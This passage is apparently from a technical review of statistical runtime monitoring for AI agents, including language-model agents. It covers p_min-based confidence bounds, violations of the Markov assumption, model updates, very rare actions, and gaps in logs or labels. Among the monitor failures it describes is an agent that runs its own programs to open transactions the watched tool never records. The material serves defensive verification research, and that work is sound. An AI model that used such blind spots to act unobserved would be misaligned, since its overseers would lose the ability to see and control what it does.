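No one appears to have published a test of a p_min-based confidence score on a system controlled by a neural network. Esparza and Fischer tested their score only on an artificial family of Markov chains. ProbGuard's experiments involve neural networks, but it reports a risk calculated from a learned chain. Cao and colleagues' robot-arm experiment tested a safety certificate instead. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026) measures how stable a language model's output is when its input changes slightly, rather than checking a temporal specification.

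*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes what may be the closest case. Timo Gros and colleagues used statistical model checking on a neural network that steers a car in Racetrack, a simplified driving game. The method needs an executable model of the game, in which the network picks the actions. This setup would suit a first test of the confidence score because an engineer could read p_min off the model.

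### Long memories and coarse states

A language model's next call can depend on all the text in its context, which grows with every call. If the monitor used this text as the state, no state would recur, so the verdict would stay inconclusive. Coarser states do recur, and the logs in *Automata from Agent Traces* contain only 6 to 42 kinds of event. A state machine learned from these logs could flag failing runs of a coding agent before they ended.

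Another option is to monitor only whether the required event keeps occurring. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) describes a monitor whose estimate converges to 1 if the event recurs forever and to 0 if it doesn't, under an assumption about how often the event appears. An operator can't determine from convergence alone how far to trust the estimate at a given time.

Coarse states may not form a Markov chain. Suppose the stock agent always tries three times to close a transaction and then rolls it back. The probability of a rollback after a failure, estimated from the records, is 1/3, but the true probability is 0 after the first and second failures and 1 after the third. Adding the number of failures to the state fixes this.

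*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for such dependence by comparing the chain with a second-order one, in which the next state also depends on the previous state. It computes

2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the two likelihoods and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free parameters. A negative value means that the second-order chain fits better by more than its extra parameters cost. A second check compares the predicted and observed times to success. On 15 simulated sets of second-order traces, the check of times found nothing wrong, while the likelihood comparison rejected the simple chain every time. An engineer can respond by splitting the records into more uniform groups or adding facts to the state. Neither check is designed to find a longer memory, such as a counter that changes the agent's behaviour after 500 attempts.

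Dhodapkar and Pishori's data also fail a test of the Markov property. A second-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 81.6% of the time, versus 75.3% for the simple chain, but a monitor based on the second-order chain had the same detection and false-alarm rates. This is only weak evidence that failing the test doesn't matter for monitoring, because the type of task alone predicts the violations so well.

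The bound of (1 − p_min)ᵏ on the chance of missing an exit holds without the full Markov property, as long as some state of the candidate has an exit that the agent takes with probability at least p_min every time it leaves that state, whatever happened before. An agent that becomes more likely to give up with each failure can meet this condition, but one that never gives up before its 500th attempt doesn't. Verdicts on deadlines and on the "done" call remain valid in either case because they don't depend on the states, as do the bounds from conformal prediction because they don't assume a Markov chain.

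### Updates

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, points out that developers continually update language models. An agent's owner may also change its instructions or tools. Each change can alter the transition probabilities or create a new exit, so the log should record the version of every part, and the monitor should restart its counts after each change.

Frequent updates limit the confidence that a monitor can reach. Suppose the stock agent leaves each state of its candidate 100 times a day. If p_min = 0.01, it needs 459 departures from each state, which takes five days. Lowering p_min to 0.001 raises that to 4,603 departures, or about 46 days, so a monthly update would always come too soon. If the provider doesn't announce its updates, the prediction scores of Henzinger and colleagues may show that a learned model no longer fits.

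If a transaction ended or the agent missed a deadline before an update, that remains true afterward. Automatic rollbacks also keep working. But a verdict on GF progress reached before the update applies only to how the old version would have continued.

### Actions far rarer than p_min

Language models usually sample each token from a distribution that gives every possible token some positive probability. A particular tool call consists of many tokens, so its probability may be far below any p_min that an engineer would assume. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found rare transitions in driving too, some with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. With a p_min of 10⁻⁵, the monitor would need about 460,000 visits to each state of the candidate, or almost 13 hours per state at ten readings a second.

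For a language-model agent, these tiny probabilities can make the verdict correct but useless. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so it has finitely many possible contexts. If a rollback has a positive probability in every context, those probabilities have a positive minimum, and an agent that runs forever will almost surely roll back its transaction. GF progress then holds with probability 1 even for an agent that has repeated the same failing call a million times. By the same reasoning, the agent will almost surely make every forbidden call it can make. Developers can set a model to exclude unlikely text, which removes many of these unlikely actions, but the remaining probabilities may still be very small.

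The remedy is to ask about a limited number of steps. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a model's own output probabilities, drops the branches below a threshold and bounds the resulting error. Likewise, if the moves that a monitor ignores have a total probability of at most one in a million at each step, ignoring them adds at most 0.1% error to a verdict on the next 1,000 steps, but a verdict on the infinite run is no longer reliable.

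### Events missing from the log

An agent that can run its own programs may open a transaction without using the tool that the monitor watches, leaving the monitor's trace incomplete. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) states that its certificates for agents' actions assume, among other things, a complete trace and a properly working recorder. For the stock agent, the monitor can regularly compare its queue with the database's own list of open transactions.

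The effect of a gap in the log depends on which event is missing. If the event that opens a transaction is missing, the monitor may miss a violation. If the closing event is missing, the monitor may raise a false alarm and roll back a transaction that has already ended. As long as the recorder doesn't invent events, an alarm for a rule such as "never delete a customer record" is correct even when the log has gaps, because the recorded deletion did happen. But if the log is incomplete, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that no record was deleted.

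Labels can also be wrong. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label tasks and tool outputs written in ordinary language, and other monitors rely on detectors for personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming that such errors are independent. Suppose data leaks only if a filter and a detector both fail, each with probability 2%. The chance of a leak is 0.04% if the failures are independent, but it can be as high as 2% if both fail on the same unusual inputs.

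The monitor's own program may also contain errors. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that most monitoring tools in use are unverified. It presents a monitor, with a machine-checked proof of correctness, that detects conflicts between agents that share data, such as a record that changes between two reads. The proof covers completed histories of operations, where a finite trace is enough to decide whether a conflict occurred.
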